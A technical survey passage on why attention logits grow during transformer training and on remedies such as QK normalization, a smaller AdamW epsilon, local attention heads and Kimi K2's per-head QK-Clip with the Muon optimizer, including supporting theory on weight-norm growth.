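The dot product of a query and a key can grow because the vectors get longer or because their directions become more similar. Wortsman and colleagues measured both and found that the vectors got longer as the instability developed, while the cosine of the angle between them did not increase in a way that could account for the instability. This helps explain why QK normalization works, since it resets the lengths of both vectors.

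Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with a squared ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and squares the others, and divided the result by the square root of the sequence length. The logits still grew, so softmax saturation can't be what starts the growth.

Wortsman and colleagues favor an explanation based on the fact that an attention logit depends on the product of two weight matrices. If all the weights in a layer double, the output of an ordinary matrix multiplication doubles, but the attention logits quadruple. In their experiments the learning rate largely determined how big the weights became, so a high rate would push up the attention logits before anything else. This explanation fits the measurements, although the team did not isolate weight size from the other effects of a high learning rate.

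### Forecasting a failure at 4.8 billion parameters

Reproducing a known failure is useful, but a training team would rather know before a run starts whether it will fail. Wortsman and colleagues tried to predict this from the max logit in smaller models without QK normalization. They proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the max logit in the first block, where it was usually largest, at step 2,000. Much earlier values were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had long since diverged.
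2. They noticed that every run with a max logit above 10,000 diverged.
3. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the max logit as a function of model size.
4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters.
5. They trained that model, and it diverged.

The max logit in the new model was also close to the value that the curve had predicted. This is the more impressive result, because earlier plots had already shown larger models diverging at lower learning rates, so a failure at the next size would not have been surprising. Still, this was only one forecast for one run, one step up in model size. The learning rate was also ten times ViT-22B's peak rate, which is far from the settings that teams use for expensive models.

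Researchers had found the threshold by watching runs fail. To test whether it could be found without such runs, Wortsman and colleagues took a network with only 10 million parameters and rescaled its queries and keys to force the max logit to roughly a chosen value. The loss began to get worse at a max logit of around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

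This experiment supports the idea that large logits are harmful in themselves, since the small network had no other reason to fail. But its problems began at logits about ten times smaller than the threshold from the training runs. The authors call the experiment an initial step, and the two numbers are not quite comparable, because the small network could not reduce its logits when they became harmful. A logit of 10,000 is also not a sign of instability in every model. CogView's attention scores were very large too, but most of their size was an offset that does not affect the softmax output.

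### Growing activations and shrinking gradients

Wortsman and colleagues then looked for failures that nobody had documented, by plotting internal quantities against model size and checking where the trends led. The typical size of the gradient, measured as its root mean square, fell as models grew and as learning rates rose. At the largest model and highest rate it approached 10⁻⁸. That number also appears in AdamW, as the default value of a constant called epsilon (ε):

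update = v / (√u + ε)

Here v is a running average of the gradient and u is a running average of its square. For a steady gradient, v and √u are about equal, so the update is close to one whatever the gradient's size. Epsilon prevents division by zero and should be negligible. But if the gradient shrinks to 10⁻⁸, the update falls to a half. At 10⁻⁹ it is only about 0.09, so the layer almost stops learning.

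Growing activation norms may explain why gradients shrink at high learning rates. A Pre-LN model normalizes the residual stream once more after the last block, and during backpropagation this step divides the gradient by the norm of its input. High learning rates produce larger block outputs, which accumulate over depth and increase the norm of the residual stream. The gradient that flows back into the blocks therefore gets smaller. Activation growth here makes training gradually stall, although it is usually associated with exploding values.

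Lowering epsilon fixed the problem. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, reducing it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. In the ViT-22B work, researchers had looked inside the network because a run was failing. Here, they identified the epsilon problem from the trend in the gradients before any large run had reported it. This is the best example in the early literature of using an internal diagnostic to find an instability rather than to explain a known one.

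### Long sequences and dense local dependencies

High learning rates make logits grow, but some runs fail at ordinary rates. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (Hajra, 2025) traces some of these failures to long sequences. In text and speech, the next token depends heavily on many of the tokens just before it. Each position needs its own pattern of attention to nearby tokens, so a sequence of 8,000 tokens needs 8,000 patterns.

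An attention head computes its logits from query and key vectors of length d, which is often 64. The table of logits, with one row per query and one column per key, is the product of two matrices made of these vectors, so its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed d. The desired attention pattern, however, has a rank close to the sequence length. Hajra argues that heads compensate for this mismatch with ever larger logits.

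A simplified example shows why that might happen. If thousands of keys share a space of 64 dimensions, some unwanted keys will point almost the same way as the wanted one. If the cosine with the query is 1 for the wanted key and 0.99 for an unwanted one, their logits differ by only 1%. Giving the wanted key about 150 times the weight of the unwanted one requires a gap of 5 between their logits, so the wanted key's logit must be 500.

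This intuition is unproven and depends on experiments for support, because softmax can turn a low-rank table of logits into a full-rank table of weights. Hajra cites a 2023 result by Likhosherstov and colleagues that a head dimension growing only with the logarithm of the sequence length can approximate such patterns. He replies that the approximation leaves small errors on the other tokens, which can add up over a long sequence.

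In an artificial task, an attention head had to reproduce a fixed pattern in which each token attended to a random half of the previous 50. With 25 dimensions, the logit needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the sequence grew from 100 to 2,500 tokens. A head restricted to the last 50 tokens needed much smaller logits that hardly changed beyond 500 tokens. Doubling the dimension to 50 reduced the growth in the unrestricted head but left it well above the restricted one.

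Hajra then trained the smallest GPT-2 model on books, at a peak learning rate of 0.0006. With 64 dimensions per head, training was stable at a sequence length of 512 tokens but diverged at about 2,000 and 8,000. At 2,000 tokens, training also diverged with 128 dimensions per head, but not with 256 or 384. Longer sequences give each batch more pairs of tokens, which would raise the max logit a little by chance, but that seems unlikely to make training diverge.

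Hajra replaced just one of the 12 heads in each layer with a head limited to the last 100 tokens, and training stayed stable up to 32,000 tokens, at least for the 20,000 steps in the experiment. Logits also fell in the unrestricted heads, as one would expect if they no longer had to handle local patterns. In another test, Hajra blocked randomly chosen connections within 100 tokens. Training failed with 10% or 50% of them blocked and was stable with 90% blocked. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot attend to most nearby tokens is also learning a different task.

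Runs that diverged in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but low precision, remained stable in 32-bit precision. Near 10,000, neighboring BF16 numbers are 64 apart. A difference of 64 between two logits is enough to turn evenly shared attention into one-hot attention, so rounding errors can be harmful when logits are large. Wortsman and colleagues also trained in BF16, so their threshold of 10,000 may partly reflect the number format.

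QK normalization also stabilized the long-sequence runs, but the model learned more slowly. Its loss after 25,000 steps was about 3.16, compared with 2.77 for the model with local heads. Hajra concludes that local heads address the cause of the instability, while QK normalization treats a symptom. That may be right for long sequences, but it can't explain attention logit growth in general. Wortsman and colleagues produced the failure with sequences of 512 tokens, the length at which Hajra's model trained without trouble, and they used rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding token positions that Hajra found to improve stability. A high learning rate and a long sequence seem to be separate causes of the same failure.

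### How well small models stand in for large ones

A small model at its normal settings can easily miss a problem. Hajra trained models of four sizes, four times each, and counted the runs that became unstable within 25,000 steps:

| Sequence length | 6.5 million parameters | 35.4 million | 100.3 million | 733.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 tokens | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
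| About 4,000 tokens | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Anyone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that both sequence lengths were safe. Small models are informative when researchers push them toward failure by changing the learning rate, the sequence length or the logits, and then compare several sizes.

In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, learning-rate sensitivity still rose with model size after they added two known remedies, QK normalization and z-loss. Sensitivity rose faster when they added layers than when they widened them. Longer warmup reduced it, especially in the larger models, as did keeping weight decay independent of the learning rate. Common software multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so a higher learning rate also means stronger decay.

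They also tried µParam, a set of scaling rules meant to let teams tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one. The best learning rate stayed about the same across sizes, but models without QK normalization still failed at high learning rates. A team could therefore reuse the right learning rate and still know little about how close the large model is to diverging.

This evidence mostly doesn't cover loss spikes, since the DeepMind study dealt with slow divergence. Its optimizer settings may also have made spikes less common. In AdamW, β₂ sets the length of the memory in the running average of squared gradients, and earlier work by Cohen and colleagues had found spikes only when this memory was long. Wortsman and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.95, which gives a fairly short memory. A stable small run at that setting is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger run with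 a longer memory will spike.

The numerical results also may not apply to other optimizers. The forecast for the 4.8-billion-parameter model relied on how quickly AdamW enlarges the query and key weights at a given learning rate. A different optimizer can enlarge them at a different pace, so a team that switches has to measure the max logit again.

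## Kimi K2: monitoring the max logit and clipping the weights

In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights in its language models. Attention logits then grew more readily. The company's engineers were already recording the max logit, and for Kimi K2 they modified the optimizer to shrink a head's query and key weights whenever that head's max logit passed 100.

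The main source is *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report, which describes the method and its results. Jianlin Su, one of the model's developers, also describes the failed attempts in a blog post of 12 July, *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey* (Su, 2025). Su wrote in Chinese and the English versions rely on machine translation, so small differences in wording matter little.

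### An early warning in Moonlight

AdamW sets a step size for each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient and adjusts that average so that its singular values are roughly equal before using it to update the weights. Each step therefore changes the weights by similar amounts in every direction, instead of mostly in a few. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Muon 在大语言模型训练中的可扩展性研究*, the Chinese edition of a 2025 Moonshot report. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation.

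The first problem with Muon was that, without weight decay, some weights and layer outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range in which BF16 is precise. In a model with 800 million parameters, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, and its loss was 0.023 lower at step 24,000. By step 66,000, the version with weight decay had the lower loss, by 0.017. The growth had probably made the model worse without causing a crash, so a team that watched only for diverging runs would have missed it. Liu and colleagues also had to apply weight decay to the learned gains of the normalization layers, because otherwise the layer outputs became too large.

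They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The loss and gradients stayed smooth, but in certain layers the max logit passed 100 early in training. It peaked at about 120, according to Su, and then fell without intervention. The max logit stayed lower in an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW.

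To judge whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues counted the large logits and found that only about one in 10,000 exceeded 100. They took this low share and the later decline of the maximum logit as signs of healthy training. But even a small share of large logits can matter, because softmax gives most of the weight to the largest scores. In a sequence of 8,000 tokens, a head computes about 32 million scores, so one in 10,000 is about 3,200, enough to determine where many tokens attend.

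The ViT-22B researchers had looked at attention logits because a loss had diverged. By early 2025, at least one team, Moonshot, was recording them before it had a failure to explain. It published the curves, from a run with no signs of instability, in an appendix on stability.

### Past 1,000 in a larger model

When the Kimi team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, its max logit quickly passed 1,000. Su writes that the main difficulty arises in models with more than 100 billion parameters, so this was probably one of several runs with the problem. He defines a "MaxLogit explosion" as a rise that is at least linear and shows no sign of leveling off over a long period.

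The Kimi team write that logits of this size usually lead to instability, including large loss spikes and occasional divergence. They acted on the measurement without reporting that the 53-billion-parameter run itself had failed. The figure is near the level at which the performance of Wortsman and colleagues' small network began to degrade, though well below their divergence threshold of 10,000 for AdamW.

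The difference between 120 and 1,000 may be due to optimizer settings as well as model size. The K2 report calls the optimizer in the larger run "vanilla Muon", a phrase the Moonlight report had used for Muon without weight decay. In the K2 report, the phrase probably means only Muon without QK-Clip, since that is how the report labels a smaller experiment. If the larger run also lacked weight decay, it had one less limit on logit growth.

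Returning to AdamW would have given up Muon's efficiency, which mattered to the Kimi team because they expected high-quality text to become scarce and wanted the model to learn as much as possible from each token. AdamW also might not have solved the problem. In the team's experiments, Muon was more prone to exploding logits, which they attribute to the way it enlarges singular values. But Su reports that the team also found exploding logits in DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model trained with Adam.

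### Why the known remedies did not fit

Su rejects stronger weight decay, which would have restrained the logits, because it noticeably worsens the model. Soft-capping, which Google used in Gemma 2 before changing to QK normalization, harms the model less. But it bounds each logit only after the tanh, so the dot product that goes into the tanh can keep growing. Su says his team's tests confirmed this.

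Capping logits with a tanh keeps extreme values out of the softmax, but the weights that produce them may still grow, partly because the tanh flattens out at large inputs. With a cap of 50, a raw logit of 100 passes on about 7% of its gradient, and a raw logit of 1,000 passes on a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁷. Training then has almost no signal to bring the larger logit back down. Raw logits of 1,000 and 2,000 also become practically identical after capping.

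QK normalization would have controlled the logits, as Su acknowledges. The obstacle was K2's use of multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that saves memory when a model generates text. The conflict arises as follows:

1. A model that is generating text stores information about all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. Ordinary attention stores a separate key and value for each head, which takes a lot of memory in long texts.
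2. MLA stores one compressed vector c per token, and all heads share it. Each head has its own matrix W_kc, which turns c into that head's key.
3. During training, the network computes the keys in full. For a token with input x, the logit is (xW_qc) · (cW_kc), leaving out the constant √d.
4. During generation, the network moves the key matrix to the other side of the product and computes (xW_qcW_kcᵀ) · c. The result is the same, but the network now works directly with the stored vector and never computes the key.
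5. QK normalization divides each key by its own root mean square, which differs for every token and every head. Computing it requires the key, and no fixed matrix can perform the division. The model would have to rebuild the keys of all earlier tokens, in every head, each time it generates a new one.

These steps cover only the content part of the logit. MLA adds a smaller rotary part, which encodes token positions by rotating vectors. The rotation depends on position, so the network cannot fold it into a fixed matrix. MLA therefore stores a separate rotary key directly for each token, and all heads share that key.

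The phrase "not applicable" in the K2 report is slightly too strong. A model could store each key's root mean square as one extra number per head and token, though this would use up some of the memory that MLA saves. *QK-Normed MLA*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, combined QK-norm with MLA. Still, the team had good reason in 2025 to look for a remedy that didn't change the attention formula.

### Attempts that failed

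Su writes that the team tried several other fixes before finding its solution. Lowering the learning rate for only the query and key weights did not work, and neither did increasing their weight decay. He gives no numbers or curves for either attempt, so other teams can't tell what values the team tried or whether the changes slowed the logits' growth without stopping it.

Partial QK normalization came closest. MLA builds each logit from four vectors: a content query, a content key, a rotary query and a rotary key. Only the content key is unavailable during generation, so the team normalized the other three. This lowered the max logit, but the model then performed very poorly on long texts. Su does not explain why. Large logits also remained possible, because an unnormalized content key can grow arbitrarily long even when the query's length is fixed.

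The team also considered limiting the singular values of the query and key matrices. This would bound the logits, but Su objects that it takes a lot of computation and is still indirect. A matrix may have a large singular value in a direction that real inputs hardly use, and reducing that value would change the weights with little effect on the logits.

All these methods acted on something that influences the max logit, and the team had to hope that this would limit it. Su instead used the max logit itself to decide when to rescale the weights and by how much.

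### The QK-Clip rule

QK-Clip needs a threshold τ, which was 100 for K2. For each head, it compares the threshold with the largest attention logit in the current batch:

γ = min(1, τ / S_max)

If a head's max logit is below the threshold, γ is one and the weights don't change. Otherwise, the head's logits need to be multiplied by γ. Since a logit is the product of a query and a key, ordinary attention can split the reduction equally by multiplying both the query and key weight matrices by √γ. MLA needs a different split for the rotary part because all heads share the rotary key, so changing it for one head would affect every other head in the layer.

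In each training step, the method therefore works like this:

1. The network processes the batch as usual and records the max logit of every head.
2. Muon updates all the weight matrices.
3. For each head above the threshold, QK-Clip multiplies the content query weights and the content key weights by √γ.
4. It multiplies the head's rotary query weights by γ and leaves the shared rotary key weights as they are.

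Suppose a head has a max logit of 400, of which 300 comes from the content part and 100 from the rotary part. With a threshold of 100, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5.

| Part of the logit | Before | Query weights multiplied by | Key weights multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Rotary | 100 | 0.25 | 1 (unchanged) | 25 |
| Total | 400 | | | 100 |

The calculation is exact only for the weights and batch that produced the max logit. Muon updates the weights after the max logit is recorded and before QK-Clip rescales them. If that update lengthens the query and the key by 1% each, the logit in the example ends up at about 102. The next batch may also contain a pair of tokens with a higher score. A head can therefore exceed the threshold briefly, until QK-Clip corrects it one step later.

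QK-Clip also shrinks the head's ordinary logits, because it multiplies every logit in the head by the same factor. In the example, a token that gave two other tokens logits of 8 and 4 would now give them 2 and 1, so its attention to the first would fall from 98% to 73%. A drop that large in one step would disrupt the head. In practice, QK-Clip rescales most heads soon after they cross the threshold, when the change needed is small. A max logit of 101 gives a γ of 0.99, which hardly changes the attention weights.

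The Kimi team define the max logit as the largest logit, whereas *QK-Clip* (2025), another translation of Su's post, defines it as the largest absolute value of any logit. A logit of −500 would trigger clipping only under the second definition. A single very negative logit does little harm, because softmax gives that token almost no attention.

The team combined Muon, weight decay and QK-Clip under the name MuonClip, which also corrects Muon's step size. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, Muon's raw update has a root mean square of 1/√max(n, m), so large matrices would change too slowly and small ones too fast. MuonClip multiplies the update by 0.2 · √max(n, m), which brings the root mean square to 0.2 for every shape. Liu and colleagues chose 0.2 because the root mean square of AdamW's updates is typically between 0.2 and 0.4, so they could reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW. They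 had also warned that treating each key or value head as a separate small matrix makes Muon's updates too large and training unstable.

### From one reading per layer to one per head

The first version of QK-Clip used a single max logit for each attention layer and rescaled all heads in the layer together. This stopped the explosion, but when Su and his colleagues recorded the max logit separately for each head, they found that only a few heads per layer had exploding logits. The rescaling had shrunk the other heads' weights unnecessarily.

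This damages the other heads over time. Suppose one head's max logit grows back to 101 after every step, while the other heads in the layer have a max logit of 20. A rule for the whole layer multiplies all the heads' logits by 0.99 each time. The first head's growth cancels the reduction, but the other heads' max logit drops to about 7 after 100 steps and below 0.001 after 1,000, unless the gradient pushes it back up. A head with logits that small spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, so it can no longer pick out particular ones.

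The final version therefore measures and clips each head separately. It leaves the shared rotary key unchanged because clipping that key would affect every head.

Recording the max logit for each head separately led to the finding and changed the remedy. Looking at individual heads would count as interpretability in Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense, but judged by its stated aim, which was to stop a training method from damaging healthy heads, this is training work. Neither Su nor the K2 report describes what the exploding heads attended to or what they contributed to the model's output, which an interpretability researcher would probably have asked next.

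Su credits DeepSeek's method for balancing mixture-of-experts models as an inspiration for QK-Clip. In these models, some experts can receive far more tokens than others. DeepSeek gives each expert a bias that affects how often the model selects it. After each training step, a rule raises or lowers the bias by a small fixed amount, depending on whether the expert received too few or too many tokens. Moonlight used a version of this method. QK-Clip similarly uses a handwritten rule to change some parameters based on a measurement from the network, without using the gradient.

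Su thinks clipping can be used wherever a model is unstable. For instance, if a layer's outputs explode, one could shrink the matrix that produces them. That would extend the method from attention logits to activation norms. He compares such fixes to antibiotics, which may not be elegant but often work quickly. He also warns that treating each output dimension separately could add too much overhead.

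### The full training run

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The Kimi team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens and report no loss spikes. They plot the loss at every step after the very beginning of training, without the smoothing that can hide short spikes.

According to Su, the first heads crossed the threshold after about 7,000 of roughly 220,000 steps. Muon then kept raising the logits while QK-Clip lowered them, so the max logit stayed near 100 for a long time. After about 70,000 steps, it fell below 100 in all heads, although the threshold had not changed, and clipping stopped. At 67 million tokens per step, clipping was active from about 0.5 trillion to 4.7 trillion tokens.

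Over that period, 12.7% of the attention heads exceeded the threshold at least once. K2 has 3,904 heads (61 layers of 64), so QK-Clip changed about 500 of them. Clipping whole layers instead of individual heads would also have scaled down the weights of many of the other 3,400.

Su attributes the later decline to weight decay. He argues that a model's logits will probably fall eventually if something keeps the model stable until then. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 10 trillion tokens, or about 150,000 steps, so a falling learning rate can't explain the decline at step 70,000. With K2's settings, weight decay removes 0.002% of each weight per step, so a weight that receives no other updates takes 50,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. The timing of the decline fits such a slow effect, but other things also change as a model learns, and the team did not repeat the run with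 different weight decay.

### What would have happened without clipping

Nobody trained K2 without QK-Clip, so the smooth loss curve can't show that the method prevented a failure. A second full-size run for comparison would have been extremely expensive. Repeating the 53-billion-parameter run with clipping would have been cheaper, but the report includes only the run without it. In this respect the evidence is weaker than for ViT-22B, whose developers compared runs with and without their remedy.

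DeepSeek-V3 also gives some reason to doubt that K2 needed clipping. If DeepSeek-V3's logits exploded as Su says, its developers nevertheless finished training it and released a useful model. Su writes that in lucky cases an explosion only wastes an attention head. K2 might have finished training without clipping, perhaps with a few useless heads or some loss spikes for the team to work around. Still, a precaution with little overhead was reasonable even without proof that it was necessary, because the risk was hard to estimate in advance and a failure late in a run of this size would have wasted an enormous amount of computing time.

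The Kimi team tested whether QK-Clip makes a model worse. They trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with 3 billion total parameters and 0.5 billion active ones, and used QK-Clip in only one. They lowered its threshold to 30 to make it clip more aggressively than in K2. The two loss curves were nearly identical, and tests of the finished models showed no statistically significant decline.

This is fairly good evidence that QK-Clip is harmless in small models. It would be stronger if the report stated how many heads exceeded 30 and how often, because clipping that rarely happens would have little effect anyway. The experiment doesn't show whether clipping prevents failures, since the model without it also trained normally. For K2 itself, the main argument that clipping did no harm is that it affected only about an eighth of the heads during the first third of training.

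### The cost of recording a maximum

As described in the K2 report, the network has already computed the max logit by the time QK-Clip needs it, but retrieving it takes some engineering. With a context of 4,096 tokens, K2's heads compute roughly 500 trillion scores in a single training step. Storing them all would be impractical, so modern training software uses fused attention, which computes a small block of scores, applies the softmax, adds the result to the output and discards the scores before moving on to the next block. The full table of scores never exists in memory, so an engineer can't look up its largest entry afterward.

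The solution is to keep track of the maximum while the scores are still available. MagiAttention's *Support Muon QK-Clip*, the documentation of a software library for attention across many GPUs, explains how its developers did this:

1. Each thread on the GPU finds the largest score among the rows it is processing.
2. Neighboring threads compare their results, and the program keeps one maximum per head for the block.
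3. When a block is finished, the program compares its maxima with those of the other blocks and keeps the larger values.
4. If several GPUs share a long sequence, they exchange their maxima and keep the largest for each head.

At the end, the program has one number per head. It only needs to keep the maximum from each part of the table, because the largest of these is the maximum of the whole table. Attention entropy, which Zhai and colleagues tracked, is less convenient because it depends on all the weights in a row and would require additional running sums.

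On sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, the developers measured a slowdown of about 1% to 2.5% for standard attention patterns and 2% to 3.5% for batches that combine sequences of different lengths. These figures cover only the attention computation, so a complete training step should slow by a smaller percentage. A team that only wants to monitor its logits could reduce the slowdown by recording them only at some steps, but QK-Clip needs a current reading at every step.

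Su also notes briefly that clipping individual heads is harder in large training runs, which split each weight matrix across many GPUs, not necessarily along the boundaries between heads. The software has to work out which entries belong to which head before it can rescale them. Su says this is fairly easy to add to Muon and somewhat harder with Adam. This is probably because Muon already has to gather each matrix's complete gradient to equalize its singular values, whereas Adam can update each piece separately.

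## Mathematical explanations of why logits and norms grow

The Kimi team could stop attention logits from growing without knowing why they grew, though partial explanations already existed. Most came from people trying to make training more reliable, who usually wrote them after finding a remedy. The main exception is a 2020 study by language researchers that was not about unstable training.

### A limit on the attention logit

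Su starts from an inequality that limits the dot product of a query and a key:

|q_i · k_j| ≤ ‖q_i‖ ‖k_j‖ = ‖x_iW_q‖ ‖x_jW_k‖ ≤ ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖

x_i and x_j are the attention block's input vectors for two tokens, and W_q and W_k are a head's query and key matrices. The bars stand for the length of a vector or the spectral norm of a matrix. The first step holds because a dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, and a cosine is at most one. The last step holds because a matrix cannot stretch a vector by a factor larger than the matrix's spectral norm.

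In a Pre-LN model, normalization fixes the lengths of the inputs. With gains of one and a width of D, each input has length √D, so ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ is D. If the width is 4,096 and the head dimension is 128, the attention logit after division by √128 is at most about 362 · ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖. A logit of 50,000, the level in the ViT-22B work, would require the product of the two spectral norms to be at least 138. If the logits grow without limit, at least one of the spectral norms must too.

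This conclusion assumes that the learned gains stay moderate, since growing gains would lengthen the inputs. Logits could also grow modestly while the spectral norms stay fixed. With both norms at one, the max logit could climb from 10 to 300 if the inputs turn toward the directions that the matrices stretch most. A head that crosses K2's threshold of 100 may therefore have stable spectral norms.

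Because the limit contains the product of the two spectral norms, doubling both matrices quadruples it, just as it quadruples the logit.

Su is a model developer, and he used the inequality to explain a training failure. QK-Clip does not depend on it.

### Why weights grow during training

The inequality does not explain why the matrices grow. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had measured such growth in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* before anyone reported the ViT-22B failure. They examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, and treated the encoder's weights as one long vector. Its length grew almost exactly in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. The weight vectors of smaller models, with 38 million parameters, also grew in length.

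A simple calculation can produce this curve. If θ is the weight vector and δ is one training step, then:

‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2 θ · δ + ‖δ‖²

If each step is at a right angle to the current weights, the middle term is zero. Each step then adds its own squared length to the squared length of the weights, so t steps of equal length add an amount proportional to t, and the length of the weights grows like √t. If the steps pointed along the weights instead, T5's learning-rate schedule would allow growth as fast as e^√t. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine between steps and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly zero, which favors the right-angle explanation.

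Even when the cosine is nearly zero, the middle term can be too large to ignore. If the weight vector is 100 times as long as a step, a cosine of 0.005 makes the middle term as large as the last one. The √t curve is therefore better evidence than the measured cosines. The theory also assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used to train T5.

Merrill and colleagues, who work on the theory of language processing, wanted to know what kinds of linguistic computation training favors. As weights grow, attention approaches a limit in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring token, or equally to several tokens that tie. To see how close trained models were to this limit, they multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the representations before and after. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in T5's final layer and 1.00 in the small models. Most heads in the small models they examined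 attended either to about one token or evenly to all available tokens.

They considered this useful because such heads can pick out a token or count by averaging. Zhai and colleagues later treated one-hot attention as a pathology. Both views may be right, because in the Apple experiments a sudden drop in attention entropy destabilized training during warmup but not later.

In 2023, when QK normalization was already in use, Wortsman and colleagues connected this growth to their idea that attention logits become large first because they depend on two weight matrices. Jaehoon Lee, who led this part of the work, had written a note that year called "A random walk model of transformer parameter growth". Merrill and colleagues had earlier thanked Mitchell Wortsman for comments on their 2020 paper.

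Together, the two ideas imply that if the query and key matrices both grow like √t and nothing else changes, the logits grow like t, which is fast enough to meet Su's definition of a MaxLogit explosion. Neither paper states this prediction explicitly.

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, so the shrinkage grows with the norm until it offsets the growth from the updates and the norm levels off. In preliminary tests, Merrill and colleagues found that strong weight decay prevented norm growth, but ordinary values did not. This model can explain why logits stop rising, but not why K2's max logit later fell below 100. With constant step sizes and weight decay, the norm approaches its plateau from below and stays there. The fall would need another cause, such as gradients that start to favor smaller weights.

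Part of the 2020 paper counts as interpretability research if judged by its stated aim, which was to understand how trained Transformers represent linguistic structure. However, Wortsman and colleagues used the paper's measurements of weight growth, not its analysis of attention heads. The stated reasons for the work were linguistic rather than related to risks from AI.

### How low attention entropy can fall

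Zhai and colleagues proved a theorem connecting the weights to attention entropy instead of the max logit. They published it in the same paper as σReparam, their method of stabilizing training, and describe it as additional motivation for that method.

Let X be the table of input vectors for T tokens, and define s = ‖W_KW_Qᵀ‖ · ‖XXᵀ‖. Leaving out the division by √d, as Zhai and colleagues do, s limits the length of any row of attention logits. The entropy of that row's attention weights then satisfies:

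Ent ≥ log(1 + (T − 1)β) + s√(T(T − 1)) · β / (1 + (T − 1)β), where β = exp(−s√(T/(T − 1)))

The proof looks for the row with the lowest entropy among all rows of length s or less. In that row, one logit is high and all the others are equal and slightly negative. The gap between them is s√(T/(T − 1)), or roughly s, and putting it into the softmax gives the formula. For 100 tokens, the minimum falls quickly:

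| s | Lowest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.000004 |

The theorem gives the lowest entropy possible for weights of a given size, but this bound is very loose for real models, whose heads may have far higher entropy. In a layer of width 768 with normalized inputs, ‖XXᵀ‖ is at least 768. If ‖W_KW_Qᵀ‖ is one, s is then at least 768, or 96 after division by the √d of a 64-dimensional head. In either case the bound is practically zero, even for a healthy model. The theorem therefore shows that small enough spectral norms guarantee spread-out attention, but we can't use it to tell which models are about to fail.

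A second result, from Zhai and colleagues, concerns how fast spectral norms can grow under Adam. They consider an idealized update in which each entry is the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. Without noise, every entry is 1 or −1, so the squared entries of a w × w update matrix add up to w². The squares of the matrix's w singular values have the same sum, so the largest singular value must be at least √w, which is 64 for a width of 4,096. If the noise is as large as the signal, the minimum is still about 45.

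At a given learning rate, updates to wider matrices can therefore stretch some vectors more. This may be one reason larger models diverged at lower learning rates in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. But a large update increases a matrix's spectral norm only if it reinforces a direction that the matrix already stretches strongly.

### Why Muon might be worse than Adam

The Kimi team saw logits explode more readily with Muon than with Adam, even though Muon should be safer judging by the size of a single update. With the team's scaling, the two optimizers' updates have about the same root mean square. For a given shape and root mean square, a matrix has the smallest spectral norm when its singular values are all equal, and those of Muon's updates nearly are.

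After QK-Clip already worked, Su offered a possible explanation for this, based on how often an update overlaps with the existing weights. Each singular value of a matrix connects an input direction to an output direction. If an update contains nearly the same pair of directions as the weights, the two add up and the singular value grows. Muon's updates contain every available direction at equal strength, while Su takes Adam's to be dominated by a few, so he argues that these "collisions" are more likely with Muon.

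| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Exploding logits imply growing spectral norms | Follows from the inequality if input lengths stay fixed |
| Muon's updates use all directions about equally | True by design |
| Adam's updates are dominated by a few directions | Assumed; Su notes that other theoretical work assumes it too |
| Muon's updates therefore collide more often with existing directions | Argued without a calculation |
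| Collisions enlarge singular values | Assumed; an update with the opposite sign would shrink them |
| Growth in both matrices compounds in the logit | Follows from the product of query and key |

Su's evidence is singular-value entropy, which measures how evenly the sum of a matrix's squared singular values is spread among them. Moonlight's developers had found that it was higher in weights trained with Muon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, optimization researchers who wanted to explain why Muon learns faster, reported the same pattern in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025). They used a different model, with 160 million parameters, and averaged the results over ten random starting points.

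These measurements support the claim that Muon spreads its changes over more directions, but not the claim that the largest singular value grows faster. Singular-value entropy stays the same if every singular value doubles, and for a fixed sum of squares, a more even distribution has a smaller maximum. For example, if 100 squared singular values add up to 100, the largest singular value is 1 when they are all equal and about 7 when one of them accounts for half the total.

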